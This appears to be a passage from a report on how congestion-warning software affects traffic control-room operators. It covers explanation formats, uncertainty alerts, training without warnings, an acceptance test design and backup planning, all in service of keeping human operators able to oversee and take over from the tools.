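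One way to measure evidence is to compare how often it appears with and without the event. In the version that Le and colleagues use, the weight of a piece of evidence x for a hypothesis h is

weight = log [probability of x if h is true / probability of x if h is false]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Adding the weights is the same as multiplying the ratios inside the brackets.

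Suppose a junction jams in 5% of periods, so the odds of a jam are 1 to 19. Heavy rain falls in 30% of the periods with jams and 10% of the clear ones, a ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 19, or a 14% chance. A nearby road closure has a ratio of 10 and raises the chance to 61%. A school holiday has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers it to 44%. An operator who sees all three pieces of evidence can tell what drives the forecast and what would change it. However, the calculation assumes that the three are independent once you know whether there is a jam. If rain caused the crash that closed the road, the calculation would count some of the evidence twice.

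Le and colleagues tested this approach on 302 non-experts, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, with no prediction.

| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on every price |
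|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with a correct prediction | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. All three groups took about 18 minutes, so evidence on every price improved people's judgements without slowing them down. It could also mislead them, as it did for one high-priced house where it favoured a medium price so clearly that everyone who saw it chose medium.

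Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the software was wrong half the time, which favours any method that makes people doubt it. Compared with a prediction, evidence on every price prevented 20.6 percentage points of wrong agreement and added 6.6 points of wrong disagreement. If people behaved the same way with software that was right a share q of the time, the two effects would balance when

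6.6 × q = 20.6 × (1 − q)

which gives a q of about 0.76. With more accurate software, people would make fewer of these two errors if they simply saw the prediction. A warning that is right 32% of the time would be well below that level. The experiment did not test what people had learned about house prices, so it can't show whether evidence helps operators build up their own model.

Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to explore, and expects it to take more mental effort. The approach therefore suits an operator planning for a stadium concert next week better than one who has eight minutes before a junction fills.

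*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, which already helps control-room staff at a high-voltage electricity grid compare possible responses to a problem. The paper calls it the first AI-based decision aid in such a control room, but gives no results on how it affected the operators.

### Warning that the forecast may be wrong

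An operator who relies on congestion warnings needs to know when the absence of a warning can't be trusted. *Actionable Human in the Loop Traffic Forecasting for CCAM* (Fafoutellis, Papadatou and Vlahogianni, 2025) describes a prototype from Athens that addresses this problem. Forecasting models are generally reliable but may fail during unexpected incidents, when people need them most. Such conditions make up only about 5% of the study's traffic measurements, so the models have few examples to learn from.

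The prototype built by Fafoutellis and colleagues replays recorded traffic as if it were live. In ordinary conditions, including the usual rush-hour congestion, it uses one reliable model. When the next prediction is too uncertain, or the traffic no longer matches the expected daily pattern, it alerts a person, who sees the model's recent errors and a description of the traffic and can switch to another model trained for extreme conditions. The software records each choice. The researchers expect this to improve predictions but report no measured improvement.

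The alert could tell the operator that the model may be unreliable, so the operator would know to start looking for problems the model might otherwise miss without any warning. But it wouldn't catch cases where the model is confident and wrong. It could also interrupt operators often. The prototype uses a measurement every 90 seconds, or 960 a day, and one alert for each unusual measurement would mean about 48 alerts a day at a single location. A practical tool would have to give one alert per incident.

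An operator might not choose the better model, either. They would have to recognise that today's traffic is unlike the traffic the usual model was trained on, and good warnings may prevent them from gaining the kind of knowledge this takes. Fafoutellis and colleagues also want to find out whether software could learn to make the choice. If it could, operators would lose practice at choosing between models as well.

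Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a similar design for electricity grids, by Marot and colleagues, that would warn operators in advance when the software's confidence in its own actions is low. Their own proposal covers railways and air traffic as well as power grids, and makes helping operators learn one purpose of the interface. For example, the software could let people explore a problem, require them to contribute to the solution, or show them patterns in their own decisions. A traffic operator might discover that they divert traffic after every morning warning but almost never in the evening. These are design ideas that no user experiment has tested yet.

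### Practising without warnings

A simulator can give operators regular practice at handling jams without warnings. It is also the safest place to reduce the warnings as operators become more skilled. A new operator might begin with every warning, then receive warnings closer to the expected jam, and finally receive them only for unfamiliar closures.

The evidence that fewer warnings would help is weak. The movement experiments found at most a small benefit from less frequent feedback, and the good result after gradually weakening assistance came from a single trainee.

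On a live road, this training would delay real people. Suppose operators prevent 95% of jams with a warning and 80% without one, and each jam causes 100 vehicle-hours of delay. Withholding 100 correct warnings would then cause 15 extra jams, or 1,500 vehicle-hours of delay. Delaying a warning by a minute or two would be safer if operators still had enough time to act.

A control room also has to judge which operators are ready for fewer warnings. It might require 8 correct predictions out of 10, but an operator who is right only 60% of the time would pass about one test in six by luck. A month of predictions would be a much better guide than one session.

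The form of the initial training may matter less than the practice that follows. In a second experiment with the route-recommendation software, Woroch and Zingale (2019), in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, trained eight new participants with slides and screenshots. They compared this group with eight participants from the first experiment, who had tried the software between slides. After training, both groups completed five practice scenarios and ten test scenarios.

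The people with hands-on training did better in the first practice scenario (p = 0.02), but the slides-only group had caught up by the second. The groups did not differ significantly over the test scenarios with recommendations (p = 0.17). The slides-only group did better when they were busy (p = 0.006), perhaps because its eight members happened to be better at the task.

The early advantage could also be luck. Woroch and Zingale compared the groups separately in all 15 scenarios, and if those comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the usual 5% level would be about 54%. More importantly, the slides-only group also got hands-on experience in the practice scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn the job from slides. It also didn't test whether either kind of training helps people who get used to the recommendations and then lose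 them.

### Reviewing jams that never happened

After each scenario in the FAA experiment, participants saw the scores of all the routes they could have chosen. The screen highlighted their own choice, any better routes, and the software's recommendation, so they could see at once whether they had been right to follow or overrule the software. Woroch and Zingale suspect that this feedback helped the slides-only group catch up so quickly, but they could not test this because every participant received it.

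Operators of a real network rarely get such feedback, because after a successful diversion they can't see what would have happened without it. A control room could estimate this by running the recorded traffic through a simulator without the diversion. If the junction jammed in 35 of 100 runs with slightly different arrivals, the operator would learn that the diversion was reasonable but probably unnecessary. They could also see where the queue would have gone.

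The simulator must not get its predictions from the model that issued the warning. Otherwise, whenever the model wrongly predicted a jam, the review would show the same jam, and operators would become more confident in a mistaken warning. The control room should also check the simulator against days when nobody intervened. Even a good simulator may be wrong about a rare event, so the review should show a range of outcomes.

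These reviews take staff time and could make operators defensive if managers use them to rate individuals. A weekly discussion of a few interesting warnings, including some that operators ignored, might be enough to start with.

### An acceptance test

Before adopting a tool, a control room could compare three groups of operators in a simulator. One group would practise with warnings, another without them, and a third would make a prediction before seeing each forecast. Assigning operators at random would help make the groups comparable, and testing them without warnings at the start would measure what each person already knew.

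Everyone would practise on the same closures for the same total time over a week. The warnings should include false alarms and fail to predict some jams, both at the rates expected on the real network. On the last day, every group would face one jam without a warning, and without being told in advance, to see who was still checking the road.

The trainers would then announce that all warnings were off and close a bridge that had been open all week, sending traffic along unfamiliar routes. While it was closed, there would be 40 smaller disruptions, 20 of which would cause spillback if nobody acted. The trainers would know which 20, because they could run the same traffic through the simulator with no operator.

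They would take four measurements:

- the total delay in vehicle-hours, including delay caused by diversions
- needless interventions, or diversions in the 20 cases where the road would have stayed clear
- missed events, or spillbacks that the operator did not act in time to prevent
- prediction accuracy, measured by pausing the simulation, asking for the probability of spillback and calculating a Brier score

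The group that predicted first all week would be used to giving probabilities, which could be mistaken for better knowledge of the network. Everyone should therefore practise giving probabilities on an unrelated task beforehand. The trainers could also ask people to draw where the queue would spread.

The control room should decide in advance how large a loss it would accept. Suppose it will tolerate a group preventing up to 2 fewer of the 20 spillbacks, and that individual results have a standard deviation of 3. For an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss when the groups are equally good, each group would need

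2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 2² ≈ 36 people

or 108 in total. If scores on the first test had a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores, taking them into account would reduce this to about 18 per group. With eight in each group, as in the FAA comparison, the 95% interval would extend about 3 spillbacks in either direction. A result of "no significant difference" would then be compatible with a serious loss.

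Few control rooms have even 54 operators to spare, so several might have to run the test together.

### Three possible results

In this invented example, every missed spillback adds 100 vehicle-hours of delay. Each diversion adds 50, because the closed bridge leaves little spare room elsewhere. Always diverting and never diverting would each cause 2,000 vehicle-hours of delay, so only operators who can tell the cases apart will do better. The table shows three possible results for the two groups that practised with warnings. In all three, we assume that both groups had much less delay during practice than the group without warnings.

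| Possible result | Group | Delay (vehicle-hours) | Needless interventions (of 20) | Missed events (of 20) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For comparison | No warnings | 1,600 | 5 | 7 | 0.17 |
| Learned as much | Warnings | 1,600 | 5 | 7 | 0.17 |
| Learned as much | Predicted first | 1,550 | 4 | 7 | 0.16 |
| Learned less | Warnings | 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Learned less | Predicted first | 1,600 | 5 | 7 | 0.17 |
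| Knew but waited | Warnings | 1,750 | 1 | 14 | 0.17 |
| Knew but waited | Predicted first | 1,700 | 2 | 12 | 0.16 |

If operators with warnings learned as much as those without, the control room could adopt the tool and probably leave out the prediction step. It should first check that the test was not too hard for anyone to do well. Here the groups clearly did better than the 2,000 vehicle-hours they could have managed without any knowledge.

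If operators who saw warnings without predicting first learned less, their Brier score might be no better than 0.25, the score for answering "50%" to every question. Since the operators who predicted first did as well as the group without warnings, the control room would have good reason to adopt the tool with the prediction step. If the operators who predicted first had also done badly, the next thing to try would be more practice without warnings.

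The operators who knew but waited could predict spillback as well as anyone, yet missed twice as many events as the group without warnings. They also made very few needless interventions, which suggests that they had become reluctant to act without an alarm. They need practice at acting on their own predictions, and teaching them more about the network would probably not help. Total delay was only about 9% higher than in the group without warnings, so a control room that measured only total delay could overlook the problem.

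The test can also show whether the operator adds anything while the tool is working. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest level, a person can take over when the system fails. At the second, the person can also detect the system's errors, and at the highest, the two together do better than either alone. The period without warnings tests the ability to take over, and false alarms during practice test error detection. To test the highest level, the trainers could run the practice traffic again with software that diverts vehicles after every warning. If delays are as long with the operators as with this software, the operators are adding little to the warnings.

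### When dependence is acceptable

A control room can reasonably let operators depend on warnings if outages are rare, a missed jam causes only ordinary delay, and a backup can take over. Dependence is much harder to justify where a queue could block a hospital entrance, or where one person works alone at night.

The simplest backup is to stop adding traffic. Waymo did this in the San Francisco power cut by suspending its service, which a company can do without forecasting queues. A public road network can't close this way, so its managers need prepared plans, such as a fixed diversion for each major closure. They also need at least one person on every shift who has recently passed the test that is taken without warnings.

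A second forecasting system is useful only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. But if half of the first system's outages come from power cuts that also disable the second, both will be down at once for about 44 hours a year. A printed table of which junctions usually fill after which closures would be far less accurate, but it would still work in a power cut.

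Operators have to know when to use the backup, whatever it is. The screen should clearly distinguish "no congestion expected" from "no forecast available", and staff should practise handling the change from one to the other.

An operator who can't foresee a jam without the warning may still do a good job on most days, but managers shouldn't write a safety plan that relies on that operator as the backup when the warning fails. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to intervene and the means to do it. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.
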